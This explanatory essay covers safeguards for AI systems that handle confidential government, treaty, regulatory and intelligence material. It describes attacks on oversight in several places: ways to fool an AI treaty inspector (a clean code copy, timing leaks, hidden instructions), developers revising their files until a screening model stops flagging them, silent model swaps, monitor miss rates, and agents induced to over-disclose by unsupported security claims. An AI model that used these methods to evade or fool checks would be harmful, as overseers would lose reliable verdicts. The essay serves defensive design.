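| The inspector reads the code the developer really uses | Fingerprints that match the code on the developer's working systems | The developer supplies a clean copy |
| The answers stay within the leak limit | Tests of the answer filter, question counter and response times | Timing or another uncounted channel carries information |
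| The inspector recognises violations | 59 planted violations, all caught | Real violations differ from the planted ones, or hidden instructions change the verdict |
| People can stop the inspection and reopen its verdicts | A timed shutdown and a reviewed sample of transcripts | Only the developer can open the transcripts |

The number 59 comes from the 5% limit, because an inspector that missed 5% of violations would catch all 59 less than 5% of the time.

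The main claim follows only if all five supporting claims hold. The case should also identify any single fault that would defeat several of them. For example, a flaw in the inspector's enclave could let someone both replace the approved program and leak the code, which would defeat two claims. Joint guards around the machine would partly protect against this. Barrett and colleagues similarly say that four properties of their oversight system are sufficient together only if no two share a failure mode.

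Rowstron's prototype could not yet support this case, because its enclave is emulated and its verdicts on subjective questions can change. It could support a narrower claim about auditing published code for research, where a leak would do no harm.

Barrett and colleagues found that writing a case can change the decision. Their team spent 12 weeks on a case for a fictional robot maker that wanted an AI agent to write its code. They aimed for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm in three months, but they had not derived that figure or yet gathered evidence for the new safeguards. They first assumed that oversight would work as well on an AI as on human staff, but withdrew that assumption because no measurement could prove it wrong. They eventually replaced the decision to deploy the agent with a decision about whether to fund more safety work. A treaty body might similarly find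 that it can justify a trial but not an inspection with legal consequences.

Their safety case gives no weight to evidence the agent produced unless someone establishes the same point independently. Likewise, a regulator should not let the briefing analyst write its own safety case or choose its own tests.

Feakins and colleagues warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a document that people approve as a formality. They criticise many safety cases for advanced AI because they concentrate on tests at release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because the test planes did not crash. A public body buying a finished model cannot inspect most of the decisions made during the model's development. It can still ask for the supplier's safety case, but Barrett and colleagues note that developers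 do not currently provide such cases for customers to build on. The body's own safety argument will therefore depend mostly on the model's surroundings, and the body must update it when they change.

### How limits weaken after approval

Permissions tend to accumulate because each new one saves time. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users mostly had their own work to protect. Officials may be more cautious with a bank's filings, but they face the same temptation when a deadline is close.

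The company Gusto adopted Anthropic's classifier because frequent approval requests were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks altogether. A regulator should therefore treat slow approvals as a security problem and measure how long staff wait. It can also keep local exceptions from weakening central rules, as Anthropic's classifier does by ignoring any user's rule broad enough to let the agent run any code.

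New tools and connections can make an old permission more dangerous. In another scenario from the Five Eyes guidance, a purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems and contracts, and other agents gradually rely on it more. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the purchasing agent can then approve payments, and the logs look normal because they record every action under the trusted agent's name.

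The model a regulator uses can change without anyone there deciding to change it. Yang asked a service for Claude Opus 5 in 112 batches of work, and an older version completed 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had answered. A newer version can also be a worse safeguard. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 17.0% of the dangerous actions in Yang's tests, while Sonnet 4.6 had missed 6.8% with slightly different instructions. A regulator should log which version answers each request, and its contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing versions.

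Any of these events should trigger a review:

- The supplier changes the model, or staff change the software around it.
- Someone adds a tool, a data source, a permission or a connection to another agent.
- The body uses the system for a new kind of decision or gives it to a new group of staff.
- An incident occurs at the body, or at another organisation using the same model.
- Reviewers catch fewer seeded errors, or staff request more exceptions.
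- Three months pass without a review.

Barrett and colleagues would require new tests after any change to the model, its software or its permissions. Until the agent passes, it may propose changes to the company's code but not add them. The briefing analyst can already only make proposals, so the regulator would have to restrict it differently. The regulator could keep using the old version, or have officials analyse the filings themselves and use the new version's drafts only for comparison.

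### Matching controls to authority

In FedScoop, Gleb Tsipursky proposed an "authority ladder" for US agencies that sets stricter controls as an agent's authority grows. A body can use it to decide how much testing each system needs. For agents on the top rung, including those that run code on live systems, agencies would need an independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring and a rehearsed response to incidents. Agency leaders would approve each increase in authority as carefully as they approve access to a sensitive system. Tsipursky also wants agencies to report serious incidents in a standard form so that they can learn from each other's failures.

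This is one consultant's proposal, not government policy, but official work suggests a similar approach. The US standards agency NIST is developing separate sets of security controls for AI assistants, single agents and groups of agents. Respondents to a public consultation widely agreed that existing security practices remain relevant but need adapting for agents (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise recommends more and stronger controls where failure would do more harm, including some that limit the damage after a failure.

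The Five Eyes guidance applies a similar ladder to individual actions. Several agents would have to approve an action with moderate stakes, and a person would also have to approve one with high stakes. Yang's results suggest that approval from two models may be little better than approval from one. A fixed rule or a person with separate information would probably be a better second check.

A body could attach its safety case to the list of permissions that Tsipursky calls an authority statement, so that evidence supports each permission. If the regulator later wanted the analyst to write to banks directly, it would add that permission to the statement, test whether the analyst's letters reveal another bank's secrets, and start with routine requests for missing pages. If the analyst failed a later review, the regulator would withdraw the permission and officials would go back to writing the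 letters.

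## How far the limits hold in four governance tasks

A safety case must specify its task, because the same limits provide far more protection in some tasks than in others. Public bodies might want AI to confirm a treaty claim, screen a developer's safety files, brief leaders from secret sources, or propose terms to governments that have each told it their private positions. Regulators and intelligence agencies already use AI for work similar to the screening and briefing tasks. AI treaty verification has only reached the prototype stage, and AI mediation has only been tested in simulations and small experiments.

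### Confirming a treaty claim

A treaty could require states to test every powerful AI model for its usefulness in making weapons before its release. A foreign verifier would then want to know whether a developer ran the tests on the same model it released. To find out, somebody has to examine the model, the test records and much of the code, but the answer can be a yes or no.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the political problem as a trade-off between transparency and security. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but what it reveals may help its rivals. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his security apparatus against him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because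 inspectors would have needed to learn a great deal about civilian biotechnology, including trade secrets. Harack and colleagues add that the trade-off could vanish if a check revealed only whether a state was complying, which is what a yes-or-no inspector tries to do.

Baker and colleagues compare three ways to run the check. *Hard-coded tests* are programs that fix every step of the analysis in advance, so their designers have to foresee how a developer might cheat. Human auditors can follow up on something odd, but they remember what they saw. AI auditors can also follow up, and the parties can wipe the AI's memory afterwards if it runs on a machine both can examine. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough. Rowstron's prototype has since audited whole research projects, but its more subjective verdicts often changed between runs,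 so reliability now looks like a larger problem than capability.

The parties can adjust how much any auditor reports. Baker and colleagues describe a range from a single yes or no to unlimited intermediate findings. In between, the auditor might name the part of the developer's declaration that needs a closer look. If the declaration has 64 sections, naming one reveals at most six more bits and gives the verifier something specific to ask about. That seems better for both sides than a bare "no", which would probably start an argument that nobody could settle.

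Harack and colleagues would keep people available for such disputes. A prover will more readily accept an automated check, while a verifier will have more confidence in a human one. Harack and colleagues suggest letting human assessors work inside a jointly guarded data centre and send out one bit per judgment. Microsoft and Huawei have set some precedent by letting governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. But the assessors would still know secrets when they left. They might be barred for some years from working for any state or major AI company, or in extreme cases have to live at an isolated site for years, which Harack and colleagues think unworkable in most situations. It makes sense to start with fixed tests, use an AI auditor for questions those tests cannot handle, and call in people only when the two sides disagree.

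Even a perfect auditor can judge only what the developer shows it. A state can demonstrate an AI capability, but it can't easily prove that it has no hidden project. Counting chips helps limit how large such a project could be. If a state has a million known AI chips and inspectors have accounted for the work of 950,000, a hidden project can use at most the other 50,000, plus any chips nobody knows about. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent kinds of evidence, including monitoring devices on chips, interviews with staff, whistleblower programmes and spying. The methods that rely on staff could start soonest, but they will weaken if AI replaces the employees who might have reported a violation.

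### Sending human inspectors instead

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China need not wait for privacy-preserving technology. Under its proposal, called Whole-Lab Inspection, each country's inspectors would work inside the other's leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They could also question employees and notice things that a list of yes-or-no questions would miss.

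The main attraction of physical inspection is speed. Inspectors could start visiting data centres to count chips almost immediately, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Scher and Thiergart also found that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. They thought that a mutually trusted AI evaluator would need favourable technical developments.

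Inspections would expose AI companies' trade secrets, which AI Frontiers largely accepts. It argues that states can already steal these secrets through employees and cyberattacks, so inspectors would change little. This is only partly convincing, because an inspector with reading rights gets nearly all the secrets at once, while a thief gets some of them, late and at some risk. AI Frontiers also cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. But an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, and a company's code is much closer to a design than to a count. Arms control specialists spent decades on information barriers because neither side would show the other its designs. The proposal would suit a moment when both governments fear the technology more than they fear each other, and AI Frontiers itself expects a shock to create the political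 will.

AI would still need limits if humans carried out the inspections. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could direct AI agents to search the company's data for possible violations. An agent that reads a rival's whole codebase and reports in free prose would leak far more than an inspector limited to yes-or-no answers. The parties could require the agent to return only file names and line numbers, and a human inspector would then open those files.

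A treaty could also divide the work by what each kind of inspector is likely to leak. People would watch the building, count chips and interview staff, while an AI auditor would read the code.

### Screening a developer's safety files

A national regulator might ask an AI developer for its test results, incident reports and internal risk assessments, then use AI to look for gaps and contradictions. No regulator appears to have announced a system for this. The nearest working example is at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which handles confidential files from drug companies.

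According to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, the FDA's AI tool, Elsa 4.0, runs on a secure government platform and does not train on companies' submissions. The agency is connecting it to HALO, a system that combines more than 40 data sources, so that staff can ask questions without uploading documents by hand. Officials said staff used to spend about half their time gathering information for reviews.

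Uploading documents by hand took longer, but it also required someone to choose what the model would see. The law firm Skadden warns its clients that the changes raise questions about the barriers between one company's data and another's. A regulator screening AI developers could keep those barriers by reading each developer's files in a separate session and comparing only short forms, as with the bank filings.

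The model's answer can be fairly narrow, listing concerns with a page number for each. The regulator also has a large advantage over a foreign verifier, because its officials may read the same pages, question the developer and often demand more documents. They can check what the model flags, but they still have to check a sample of the files it clears.

Publication is riskier. The FDA uses AI to remove confidential passages from documents it releases to the public, and officials reported 98% accuracy. If that means the tool misses 2% of confidential passages, a release containing 500 of them would expose ten. But the figure might count every decision, including easy ones to leave ordinary text alone, and the miss rate for confidential passages could then be quite different. A regulator should measure that rate separately and have a person read the redacted documents before release.

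Developers can also tailor their submissions to the AI that screens them. Skadden suggests that companies run their submissions through AI before filing, which is a sensible way to catch mistakes. But a developer could also keep revising a risk assessment until the model stopped raising concerns, without making its product any safer. This would be easier for an AI company that had built the regulator's model. The regulator should never screen a developer's files with that developer's own model, and it should keep the exact questions it asks the model private.

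Some examples from British regulators come closer to narrow, checkable answers. National Law Review describes a tool at the Competition and Markets Authority that scans public-sector tender data for patterns that suggest collusion between bidders. It reads widely and returns leads for investigators to examine. The Financial Conduct Authority's "market first responder" agent is to supervise about 9,000 small firms, using data that arrive at a billion rows a day. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) reports that the authority's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, wrote in a draft speech that agents could help staff review cases while human specialists kept making the difficult judgments.

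Agencies can announce much more AI use than they have put into practice. The US Environmental Protection Agency's inventory lists 82 AI uses, but National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) describes adoption as "much more aspirational than real". The US nuclear regulator's chief data officer says in FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) that the agency is testing models from OpenAI and Google entirely on public data. Starting with public data is prudent, but these tests provide no evidence about how well limits protect secret files.

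### Briefing leaders from secret sources

Intelligence agencies are moving faster on a much harder task. In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had used AI to produce its first intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). He expects AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analysis platforms within two years. They would help draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, while people would still make the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. The agency tested 300 AI projects in the previous year.

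This is far outside the Five Eyes guidance's limit to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, accepts that there is a risk. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes him: "We simply can’t afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech." That argument is reasonable for translation or a first draft, where someone can correct the result later, but weaker for a briefing that helps to start a war.

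In intelligence analysis, the model has to read widely because the work's value comes from combining sources, such as an informant's report, an intercepted call and a satellite photograph. Its answer has to be in prose because a leader needs to know how the evidence fits together and how certain the conclusions are.

A leader can check very little of an intelligence report. Martin's *ai and expertise*, written under a pen name by a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation, in which leaders hand over both the collecting and the interpreting because they cannot do either firsthand. A minister cannot check a report on another country's cabinet meeting by attending it, whereas a bank supervisor who doubts a briefing can open the filing. The agency's own analysts can read the raw reports, so much of the protection against errors depends on them, and a report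 produced and delivered with no human involvement would lose it. Using AI to verify findings replaces only part of that protection, since models often miss the same things.

A model might write in a briefing that three reports describe missile units moving towards a border. That could be true even if all three came from one defector who had talked to three agencies. Naming the source would expose the problem but might get the defector killed. Ordinary software could instead attach a random code to each original source, so that the reader would see the same code three times. This would catch repeated sources, but not a contrary report that the model left out.

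A model's leanings also matter. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, put tens of thousands of questions about international crises to eight models. *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (KIOS, 2025) reports that GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17% of scenarios, while Llama, Qwen2 and Gemini favoured escalation up to 45% of the time. The models also tended to give more aggressive advice to an imaginary American, British or French diplomat than to a Russian or Chinese one. Those models are now old, but an agency can run the same test on a new one by swapping the countries' names.

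An isolated network, a lack of tools that can send data out, and a short list of readers still protect the sources well. A fixed answer format and a cap on leakage help little when the answer is several pages of prose. An agency should also write its own restrictions rather than rely on the supplier's terms, because Ellis said the CIA would not let private companies dictate how it uses their technology.

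If briefings give probabilities, the agency can also check them later against what happened, although a warning that leads a government to act may prevent the event it predicted.

### Proposing terms to governments

A mediator could find better deals if each government privately disclosed what it would accept. No government appears to have let an AI system mediate using its real positions. Governments now use or test more ordinary tools. The Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev said in November 2026 that AI can draft a diplomatic agreement and then adjust it to better reflect Russia's position, a use that serves one side, as the Romanian outlet Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială* reports. A Washington think tank built a program to look for common ground on ending the war in Ukraine, but the program learned each side's position from news articles,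 according to KIOS. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center are studying how AI might fit into negotiations, according to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026).

The case for a sealed mediator comes from economics. In *NDAI Agreements* (2025), an inventor can earn only a fraction of an idea's value without a partner. The inventor has to reveal the idea to persuade a buyer, but the buyer can then use it without paying, so the inventor reveals nothing and no sale takes place. The paper proposes letting each side's AI agent negotiate inside an enclave that releases only the final agreement and deletes everything if the talks fail. A government that reveals how much it would concede has much the same problem as the inventor. *Conditional Recall* (2025) develops the idea of hardware that can credibly forget, but notes that researchers have demonstrated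 side-channel attacks on such hardware. *Redesigning Disclosure Norms for AI-Mediated Commercial Negotiations* (Pelled and Naftali Ben-Zion, 2026) proposes a similar intermediary for business contracts.

Thiessen, Bunzl and Beaumont (2026), in *Escaping the Multipolar Trap in Global Climate Negotiations*, apply private disclosure to states. Each state would enter its priorities on many linked issues into a neutral platform. The software, which Thiessen invented, would then search for packages that leave every state better off than it would be without a deal. Their simulation illustrates how such packages might emerge from assumed priorities, but it does not model how diplomats bargain or show that governments would enter their real priorities.

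Even a sealed mediator can reveal one side's limit to the other through its proposal. Suppose one government would pay up to $12 billion for the use of a port, and the other would accept no less than $8 billion. If the mediator splits the difference, it proposes $10 billion. The first government knows its own limit and the rule, so it can work out that the second would have accepted 2 × 10 − 12 = $8 billion, and can use this in the next negotiation.

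The rule also rewards lying. The buyer would cut the proposal to $8.5 billion by claiming a limit of $9 billion. If the seller also exaggerated and demanded at least $11 billion, the mediator would find no deal, although one existed.

A safer rule is for software to pick a price at random, ask each side privately whether it accepts, and announce only whether both did. Neither side can improve the price by lying, and a single attempt reveals at most one bit of information. But a random price between zero and $20 billion would be acceptable to both sides only 20% of the time, and repeated attempts would reveal more.

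Experiments suggest that AI can be a useful mediator when little is at stake. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play a seller arguing with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey, with either no mediator, a novice human mediator or an AI mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see each side's priorities. The AI reduced negative emotion more than the humans did and suggested more trade-offs, but the evidence that it helped people reach better joint deals was only marginal. The priorities people stated before and after the task correlated only moderately (0.58). A government's private position may also shift during talks, so a mediator could optimise for something the government no longer wants.

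War is a much harder subject. In June 2025 the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT) asked six leading models for advice on conflicts in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. IFIT's *innovations in peace negotiations and conflict resolution* reports that the models gave dangerous advice without asking the basic questions a human mediator would consider essential. Newer models may do better, but a body would need to run a similar test on one before letting it propose a ceasefire.

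If governments send AI agents into the enclave, the agents also have to detect whether it is safe to reveal information. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) gave ten models an invention to sell and scored how much the models revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the selling agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in an enclave | 0.30 |
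| It was in an enclave, with no proof | 0.45 |
| It was in an enclave, and the security check passed | 0.47 |
| It was in an enclave, but the security check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models became more guarded after a failed check, but an unsupported claim that the enclave was secure raised disclosure on average almost as much as a passed check. Models also reacted to a passed check in opposite ways: it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score from 0.24 to 0.64 and cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.57 to 0.16. The enclave and the checks were simulated, and a model might have had other reasons to hold back. Still, officials should verify the hardware themselves and set firm limits on what their agent may disclose, since a rival might get it to disclose more just by telling it that the enclave is secure.

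Each government can check whether a proposed package is better for it than no deal, but without seeing the other side's secrets it cannot tell whether the mediator favoured that side or overlooked a better package. An ordinary optimisation program is easier to check, since all sides can inspect its rules beforehand and agree on how it shares the gains. A language model that argues for its proposal is harder to inspect and may persuade a tired delegation to accept less than it could get.

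The language model should probably have a smaller job. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an AI prepares each person for talks in a private session. It is instructed to ask questions without suggesting outcomes, and a second agent reviews each message before the person sees it. Two governments could each use a separate model this way to clarify their priorities, then enter the results into a program both had inspected.

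### The four tasks compared

| | Treaty claim | Safety files | Secret briefing | Private positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the system must read** | The model, the code and test records | One developer's files at a time | Reports from many secret sources | Every government's priorities and limits |
| **How wide the answer must be** | Yes or no, perhaps with a section number | A form with page references | Several pages of prose | A package of terms, perhaps with reasons |
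| **Who can check it** | Not the verifier, except through planted cases and cleared assessors | Officials, who can open the files | The agency's analysts, but rarely the leader | Each government, for its own benefit only |
| **Limits that still work** | Nearly all, including a cap on total leakage | Separate sessions, no outgoing tools, a fixed form | Isolation and a short list of readers | A sealed machine, deletion, an inspected program |
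| **Harm that remains** | A false yes, or a project nobody declared | A missed danger, or files written to satisfy the model | A slanted account that leads to an irreversible decision | A biased deal, or a leak of everyone's limits |
| **Stage reached by late 2026** | Prototypes | Related tools in use at regulators | In use at the CIA | Simulations and small experiments |

### Testing the pattern

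In the tasks in the table, a public body can usually tolerate an AI system reading widely when its answer is narrow and someone can check it, as with the tool that looks for collusion among bidders. The limits protect less when the answer has to be broad and persuasive and is hard to verify, as with the secret briefing.

The treaty inspector does not quite fit either, because its answer is narrow but the verifier cannot check it. A narrow answer mainly protects the party whose secrets the system reads, while a checkable one protects the party that relies on the answer. In a treaty, these parties are different states. A developer could therefore be safe from leaks while the verifier received an unreliable "yes", so the two sides need to test separately for leaks and for unreliable answers.

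The port negotiation is a different kind of exception. The answer was very narrow, just one number, and the buyer could easily check that $10 billion was below its limit. But the number still revealed exactly what the seller wanted to hide, because how much an answer reveals depends on what its reader already knows.

A broad answer can also be acceptable. A ten-page report by a regulator's model on a developer's files does little harm as long as its readers may open every file and can reverse their decision. A ten-page intelligence briefing is more dangerous, mainly because its reader can't open the underlying files or reverse a decision based on it.

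When a task falls at the dangerous end, an institution can often separate out a safer question for the AI to answer. A leader who asks what a rival intends will get an argument that nobody can check in time. But the leader could ask whether a particular missile unit has moved since Monday, and an analyst could check the yes-or-no answer against a satellite photograph. The leader and human advisers would still have to decide what any movement means.
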